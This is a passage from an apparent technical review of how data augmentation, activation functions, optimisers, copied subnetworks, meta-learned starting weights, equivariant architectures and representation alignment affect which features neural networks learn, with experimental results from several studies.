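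Shen and colleagues prove that without augmentation, their network can fit every training example and still be wrong on about half of new inputs with the rare features. With augmentation that makes all the features equally common, its error is close to zero. The proofs assume a special activation function, far more dimensions than examples and a particular stopping time. They do not rule out that longer training without augmentation would also teach the rare features.

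A shortcut also competes to be learned first. How fast the model learns it depends on the difference between how often it appears in the two classes, so shortcut-only examples slow that learning. Shen and colleagues give only an informal argument for this, but they tested it on small photographs of cats and dogs.

In one experiment, researchers added a row of random pixels to some training images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The first network trained on images with the row at a fixed height for each class. The second trained on images in which the row moved up or down by as much as two pixels on each pass through the data, while the rest of the image stayed the same. The third trained on ordinary random crops, which shift the whole image. The test images had no added row.

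When the two rows started far enough apart, they never overlapped after moving. A row in the upper half still always meant "cat", so the shortcut was as predictive as before, but moving the rows improved accuracy on the test images anyway. Random crops could improve accuracy further, probably because they also moved useful features such as ears. When the rows started next to each other, moving them mixed the two classes' positions, and the shortcut did almost no harm no matter how many images had it.

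This is the clearest evidence for the explanation, because the augmentation neither removed the shortcut nor taught the network anything new about cats and dogs. The explanation also fits the texture experiments, in which blur, noise and colour distortion increased shape bias but 90-degree rotations did not. Blur and noise make textures such as fur harder to recognise, while rotation does not.

Another experiment casts doubt on invariance as the main benefit of augmentation. Shen and colleagues replaced part of a set of 50,000 training images with single altered copies of the remaining images. As long as at least half the images were originals, a copy was almost as useful as a new photograph. One fixed copy per image gives a network little chance to learn an invariance, but it shows the network a useful feature in a second position.

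### Whether more of the same should help

The explanations differ in what they predict when designers add more examples of a kind the training set already contains.

| Explanation | Should more of the same help? | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Several rules still fit | No, if the new examples fit those rules too | Shortcut-only sequences alone never taught the hardest feature |
| Easier features come first | Yes, in large enough numbers | Networks moved from colour to shape as the training set grew |
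| Invariance is local | Only if the examples fill gaps | More angles helped with a withheld angle |
| Edits are incomplete | Not until the edits become more varied | Gains from human edits levelled off |
| Augmentation changes ease | Only for features that are still too rare | Extra examples of a common position did not help |

In another test by Shen and colleagues, the useful feature could appear at any of 15 positions. They started with a training set that covered the positions equally, then added examples that all had the feature at the same position. Unless the noise was very strong, accuracy across all positions stayed the same or fell, even though the network was convolutional.

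In the description-length theory of Marty and colleagues, the intended rule can give the shortest total description only when the amount of data is between a minimum and a maximum. In their digit experiment, networks relied on shape most when the amount of data was between these limits. Giving a network more watermark patterns to memorise raised the maximum.

They also suggest that pretraining lowers the minimum number of examples needed, because a pretrained model has already learned part of what the intended rule requires. That may be why about 400 swapped pairs changed BERT's behaviour so much, while networks trained from scratch on number sequences needed thousands of examples.

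Results with automatically edited film reviews follow no simple pattern. In *CREST* (2023), adding edits equal to 4% of the original training set improved accuracy on every outside dataset, by more than human edits did. At 85%, accuracy on these datasets had begun to fall, but it rose again when the edits covered the whole training set.

How much each alteration changes an input matters too. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, study the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. They start from an existing result, which limits the average gap to

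√(2R²I ÷ n),

where I is how much information the trained model retains about its n training examples and R reflects how widely the loss can vary. For a loss between 0 and 1, R is 0.5. With 10,000 examples and I = 100, the gap is at most about 0.07.

The limit derived for augmented data has three parts: how far the altered data differ from the original data, how much the model depends on particular training examples, and how sensitive it is to the choice of alterations. All three depend on the group diameter, which is the greatest distance an alteration can move an input. Small alterations do little to prevent memorisation. Larger ones can prevent more of it, but they make the training data less realistic.

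This helps explain why moderate augmentation often works best, but it only indirectly explains which features a model learns to use. A classifier that relies on grass can perform as well on new photographs from the same source as it does on its training photographs.

In the cases in the table, ambiguity limits what added data can determine. When several rules still fit the data, how easy each is to learn relative to the others best explains which one a model adopts. Incomplete edits explain much of what remains in the language cases. None of the five explanations predicts how far an effect will spread. For instance, none predicts that training against suggested answers would help with "Are you sure?" but not with the order of the answers.

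### When the simplest feature is the right one

Pushing models away from simple features is not always the right choice. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature also holds in new data, a network that ignores weaker features has fewer ways to overfit. In the experiments by Lovering and colleagues, pretrained models needed no counterexamples when the intended feature was the easier one.

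Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested how well the preference for simple rules suits different tasks. They changed the activation function, which each unit in a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and biases the network towards smooth, simple rules. They used a separate training loop to design a new function for each dataset.

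On four standard image classification datasets, the new activation functions brought little or no improvement. Those that started from ReLU ended up close to a smooth variant of it that is already widely used. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. The new functions closed that gap by letting networks learn more complex rules. The best level of complexity varied among the tabular datasets, and for some it was low.

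Another experiment used collages of a digit and a photograph that predicted the label equally well. A ReLU network relied on the digit. Changing only the activation function made the network rely more on the photograph, although with long enough training the networks came to rely mainly on simple features again. Neither picture is the correct one for a network to use, so the digit is a shortcut only if the designers wanted a classifier of photographs.

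The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, can have a similar effect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, with Muon, a newer one that learns features at more even rates. The networks classified handwritten digits in images where an extra pixel also predicted the label during training. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature. Stochastic gradient descent favours dominant features, so it was more accurate than Muon when the pixel no longer reliably predicted the label. Muon became the more accurate of the two as the pixel was made brighter.

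## Other ways to instil a preference

Changing the activation function or the optimiser can alter which features a network prefers, but neither is an easy way to instil a particular preference, such as classifying by shape. Other methods aim for a chosen preference by copying part of a trained network, shaping the starting weights, building a symmetry into the architecture or adding a training target for the internal representation. Researchers have compared only some of these methods directly with augmentation.

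### Copying part of a trained network

The method that Zhang and colleagues proposed is called Subtask Induction. It starts from a network that already performs a useful step, such as multiplication, as part of a larger task:

1. Collect examples of the step on its own.
2. Keep the trained network's weights fixed and learn a mask that switches each weight on or off. Training adjusts the mask until the remaining weights perform the step with all the others set to zero.
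3. Copy the selected weights into a new network of the same design, and give its other weights random values.
4. Freeze the copied weights and train the rest on the new task.

Training cannot adjust a strict on-off switch gradually, so the method gives each weight a number s and multiplies the weight by σ(βs), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The value of β rises from 1 to 100 during training. If s is 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.52 at the start and almost 1 at the end. Training also penalizes the number of weights kept, so that the selection stays small.

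The first test used arithmetic with remainders after division by 7. The new task was to compute a² + ab for numbers from 0 to 999, which the network received as arbitrary symbols. The copied weights came from a network that had learned a + ab, and the mask selected the part that computes ab. This part contained 3% to 8% of the weights in the layers the mask covered.

Training on the new task began with 1,000 examples in which a and b were equal. Several rules fit such examples, but they disagree when the numbers differ:

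| Rule (remainder after division by 7) | a = 3, b = 3 | a = 3, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a² + ab (correct) | 4 | 3 |
| a² + b² | 4 | 6 |
| 2a² | 4 | 4 |
| 2b² | 4 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues then added between 10 and 10,000 disambiguating examples in which both numbers were chosen at random. With 1,000 of these, or 0.1% of all possible pairs, networks with the copied part were almost perfectly accurate. Networks trained from scratch averaged 50.6% and did not reach perfect accuracy even with 10,000. The copied part therefore made the correct rule much easier to learn, but the networks still needed some examples that ruled out the alternatives.

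Copying the whole trained network worked no better than copying the selected part. With a random selection of weights of the same size, the new network needed about six times as much data to reach perfect accuracy. That comparison exaggerates the value of the selection, because the random weights were also frozen. When the researchers let those weights train, the network did about as well as with a copy of the whole trained network, though not as well as with the selected part. Some of the benefit evidently comes from starting with trained weights of any kind.

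How well the method works also depends on which step it copies. A part that computes a², taken from a network trained on a² + b², gave smaller and less stable gains on the same new task and never led to perfect accuracy.

### Does copying beat augmentation?

In the second test, Zhang and colleagues targeted shape bias. They divided photographs into segments and filled each with its average colour, which removes texture but keeps shape. A pretrained ResNet18 classified only 36.8% of these flattened images correctly. A mask that kept 14.9% of its weights raised this to 73.8%, so the network already contained a way to classify by shape but made little use of it.

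They copied the selected weights into a new network and trained the remaining weights on 213,000 ordinary photographs from 16 classes. For comparison with augmentation, they fine-tuned a pretrained network on the same photographs mixed with 15,400 flattened ones. They did the same with a vision transformer. The shape bias in the table is calculated from their counts of shape and texture answers on the cue-conflict images.

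| Network | Training | Ordinary photographs | Flattened images | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Subtask Induction | 80.7% | 55.6% | 55% |
| ResNet18 | From scratch | 68.9% | 24.7% | 39% |
| ResNet18 | Pretrained, then augmentation | 91.9% | 38.3% | 30% |
| ResNet18 | Pretrained, final layer retrained | 95.4% | 36.8% | 30% |
| Transformer | Subtask Induction | 83.4% | 66.0% | 42% |
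| Transformer | From scratch | 58.4% | 23.4% | 29% |
| Transformer | Pretrained, then augmentation | 84.3% | 35.1% | 30% |
| Transformer | Pretrained, final layer retrained | 97.1% | 57.3% | 52% |

Subtask Induction clearly did better than augmentation on flattened images and on shape bias. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method is more reliable, but the only direct comparison behind that claim is uneven, because the augmented networks started from pretrained weights and the others started mostly from random ones. Even the ResNet18 trained from scratch on ordinary photographs had a higher shape bias than the pretrained versions, so part of the difference comes from the starting point. A fairer comparison would train a network from scratch on the mixture of ordinary and flattened images.

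The augmentation baseline also looks weak. Only about 7% of its images were flattened, and the transformer was far less accurate on flattened images after training with this augmentation than after retraining only its final layer. In most other experiments, augmentation at least improved accuracy on the kind of input it added, and training on Stylized-ImageNet also raised shape bias.

The arithmetic test had no separate augmentation baseline, although its disambiguating examples serve the same purpose as counterexamples to a shortcut. A fuller comparison would also train the ordinary network on the 50,000 multiplication examples the researchers used to find the mask.

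Subtask Induction needs a trained model that contains the desired step, a dataset that isolates that step and a new network with the same architecture. In the image experiment, it was also less accurate on ordinary photographs than the pretrained networks, which had been trained on far more data.

### Learning better starting weights

Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks to find starting weights from which it can learn new tasks of the same kind with fewer examples. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used it to give a network a preference they had written down in advance:

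1. Define a probability distribution over artificial languages. A language is a rule for building strings, such as "an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B", which allows ACF and ACCB. Languages with shorter descriptions get higher probability.
2. Draw one language and generate separate training and test strings from it.
3. Copy the network, train the copy on the training strings and measure its errors on the test strings.
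4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a fresh copy would make fewer errors after the same training. Then repeat with another language.

Meta-learning adjusts a network's starting weights so that the network generalises well after a little training. This targets the preference directly, whereas ordinary training rewards correct answers.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network with meta-learned weights on 56 languages kept out of the meta-learning. They compared it with a Bayesian model, which searches explicitly through possible rules and can learn from very few strings. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach the same score, while the meta-learned network came close to the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days to learn one language, and the meta-learned network took at most two and a half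 minutes.

The effect on English was small when data were plentiful. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the meta-learned network had a perplexity of 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The gap was wider with a small network and one thirty-second of the text, where the meta-learned network scored 51.2 and the ordinary one 57.4.

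The clearest gains were on structures that the artificial languages had emphasised, such as repeated nesting ("The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue"). On one grammar test, the meta-learned network's whole advantage came from sentences like this. Without them, the two networks scored 73.3% and 73.2%, so the method had instilled a specific preference rather than general grammatical ability.

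To use this method, designers must express the preference as a distribution over tasks. It also worked less well with transformers than with LSTMs. McCoy and Griffiths compared it with standard training and reported that ordinary pretraining was a poor replacement for the meta-learning step. They did not test the artificial languages as extra training data alongside the English text.

### How far learned preferences carry

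If starting weights can hold a preference, the architecture might matter less than designers assume. Bencomo and colleagues tested this by meta-training 430 small models across four architectures. In one task, a model received five examples of each of 20 handwritten characters and had to classify new examples of them. The table shows accuracy on alphabets not used in meta-training.

| Architecture | Random starting weights | Meta-trained on all 30 alphabets | Meta-trained on 12 ancient alphabets |
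|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-learning on all 30 alphabets brought the transformer close to the convolutional network, but the LSTM remained poor. With only ancient alphabets, the transformer lost 34 points and the convolutional network lost 5. Meta-training on five European alphabets did almost as well as training on all 30, so the number of alphabets does not explain the drop. Built-in assumptions about images evidently helped most when the meta-training tasks differed from the test.

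Another task showed that a learned preference can do harm. Each model received noisy examples of a remainder function, such as the remainder after division by 5, and had to predict the function's other values. Models trained on odd divisors did fairly well on even ones in the same range, but all the models trained on divisors from 1 to 20 failed when tested on divisors from 21 to 40.

In that harder test, even with a noisy answer for every input from 0 to 99, the meta-trained models had mean squared errors of 52 to 113 after one training step, compared with 38 to 51 for models with random starting weights. The researchers plotted the predictions of an LSTM, which kept producing curves typical of the smaller divisors even though its examples contradicted them.

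These preferences, like the invariance learned from rotated digits, were reliable only near the training cases. Bencomo and colleagues did not include augmentation in their comparison, so the study does not show which method's effects extend further beyond those cases.

### Building in a symmetry

An equivariant architecture guarantees a symmetry for every input, so the network does not have to learn it from examples. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one, trained with and without augmentation. The task was to predict how simulated solid objects move and collide, and the augmentation rotated, shifted and reflected the scenes.

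With a small training set and the same number of arithmetic operations, the equivariant transformer did much better than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap when the models trained on the same data thousands of times, because each pass used new versions of the same scenes. When each scene appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still did better.

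That lead was roughly a factor of two in error at every amount of computation tested. The ordinary transformer's error fell in proportion to 1 ÷ C^0.268, where C is the number of operations in training, so halving the error takes 2^(1/0.268), or about 13, times as much computation. But the number of operations is an imperfect measure of training time, because the equivariant transformer's code used the hardware less efficiently. Two models with the same number of operations could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, which could cancel most of the advantage.

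*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found a lead that grew with scale. Its networks predicted the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The error again followed a power law, F ÷ C^γ, with an exponent γ that depended on the architecture.

| Network | Rotation symmetry | γ | Fall in error from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
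| Ordinary message-passing network | No | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Yes | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Yes | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Yes | 0.403 | 60% |

The same pattern appeared with training measured in hours instead of operations. Symmetry is probably not the only cause. The three symmetric networks differ from one another far more than the weakest of them differs from the ordinary network. They vary in how much detail they can represent about directions and groups of atoms, and this seems to matter at least as much as symmetry.

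Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested augmentation by training on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. The ordinary network eventually overfitted without augmentation. With augmentation, its error fell only as fast as it had with fresh data, so the gap to eSEN kept widening. In another test, they added five rotated copies of every molecule to each training step. This took six times the computation and left γ unchanged.

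Both studies suggest that augmentation can make up for a shortage of data but doesn't remove the advantage of a suitable architecture when data are plentiful. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) partly supports this with a more controlled comparison, which used one architecture for both methods and changed only the coordinate frames in which the network processed each molecule. The equivariant version improved faster as the training set grew, but augmentation was sometimes more accurate when data were scarce, which is when designers often expect built-in symmetry to help most.

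In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) asked whether a larger ordinary network could close the gap. One task was to label the parts of three-dimensional objects, such as the legs of a chair. The score measures how much the predicted and correct parts overlap.

| Network | Objects in their usual orientation | Randomly rotated objects |
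|---|---|---|
| Without rotation symmetry | 85.2% | 31.6% |
| Without rotation symmetry, enlarged | 85.4% | 32.8% |
| With rotation symmetry | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| With rotation symmetry, given a reference frame | 85.4% | 85.4% |

Extra capacity barely helped with rotated objects. However, these networks had not trained on rotated objects, so the results don't show how well augmentation would have worked. The table also shows that exact symmetry slightly reduced accuracy when objects were usually upright, because orientation is then useful information. The equivariant network recovered the lost accuracy only when it received a reference frame as a separate input. On molecules, a pass through the data took about ten times as long with the most accurate equivariant versions as with the simpler networks.

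The main limitation of built-in symmetry is that it only covers transformations designers can specify exactly. They can build rotation into an architecture because they know what it does to every input. Nobody has a comparable formula for turning one person's opinion into another's, or for every change of texture that leaves an object's shape intact.

### Training the internal representation

Designers can instead add a loss term that rewards the network for representing two versions of an input consistently. Such a term lowered accuracy on digits but not in consistency training of language models.

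How much a loss term for symmetry helps depends on what augmentation has already achieved. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) reports that networks trained with mirror-flip augmentation came close to ones with built-in symmetry, and that an invariance loss brought them closer still. Flips are an easy case because each image has only two versions. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to change its internal representation consistently when a molecule rotated. With a million training molecules, it did much better than the same kind of transformer trained on rotated copies. With four million, the two predicted energies about equally well, although the learned symmetry still improved predictions of forces.

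The most detailed comparison concerns robots. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PICA-WAM*, studied world action models, which predict both future video and the robot's next movements. Changes in lighting, background or image noise should not affect how a robot picks up a cup, but they often do. The method, PICA-WAM, adds an alignment step to augmentation:

1. Alter a training clip, for instance by changing its brightness or adding blur, and give it to the model.
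2. Give the original clip to a second copy of the model, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the first copy's weights.
3. Train the first copy so that its representation of the coming actions at layer 8 predicts the second copy's representation at layer 20.
4. Discard the second copy after training.

Zou and colleagues trained three versions of one model that differed only in the use of augmentation and alignment. They defined sensitivity to appearance as

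distance between the features of the original and altered views ÷ distance between the features at two different moments of the task.

A value of 1 means that a change in appearance alters the features as much as a change in the task does. The table covers kinds of changes that were absent from training, such as new camera angles.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Augmentation and alignment |
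|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of video features, layer 8 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Sensitivity of action features, layer 8 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Shift in the robot arm's final position | 16.4 mm | 11.2 mm | 6.2 mm |

Augmentation made the middle video layers less sensitive to appearance, but it made layers 21 to 25 more sensitive than they were in the model without augmentation. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers took a prediction for an original view, replaced the video features in those layers with features from the altered view, and measured how far the predicted actions moved. The actions moved 84% as much with augmentation alone as they did without augmentation, and 35% as much with alignment.

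The rebound probably occurs because the model must also predict the future frames of the altered clip, so its video layers must retain the altered colours and noise. By contrast, *SEIS* (2026) found that in image classifiers, which have no such task, internal invariance to changes such as rotation increased towards the deeper layers, and augmentation strengthened it. In networks that also rebuild spatial detail, the rebuilding layers stayed much less invariant. The failure in late layers may therefore not extend to models that only classify.

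On simulated scenes with altered appearance, layout or camera angle, the robot succeeded in 69.6% of trials after ordinary training, 79.0% with augmentation, and 83.1% with both augmentation and alignment. Most of the improvement came from augmentation. A control that kept the alignment step but gave both copies of the model clips with the same appearance reached 81.3%, so more than half of the gain from alignment did not depend on matching altered clips to originals.

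The results also depended on which representation the researchers aligned. Aligning the video features instead of the action features gave 81.6%, and aligning both gave 80.7%. This fits their argument that the video features need to keep information about appearance.

Alignment requires an extra pass through part of the model at every training step but adds no computation when the robot is in use. With a real robot under unfamiliar lighting, the full method raised success from 33.1% to 67.5% over 160 trials. That test did not include augmentation alone, so it does not show how much of the gain came from alignment.
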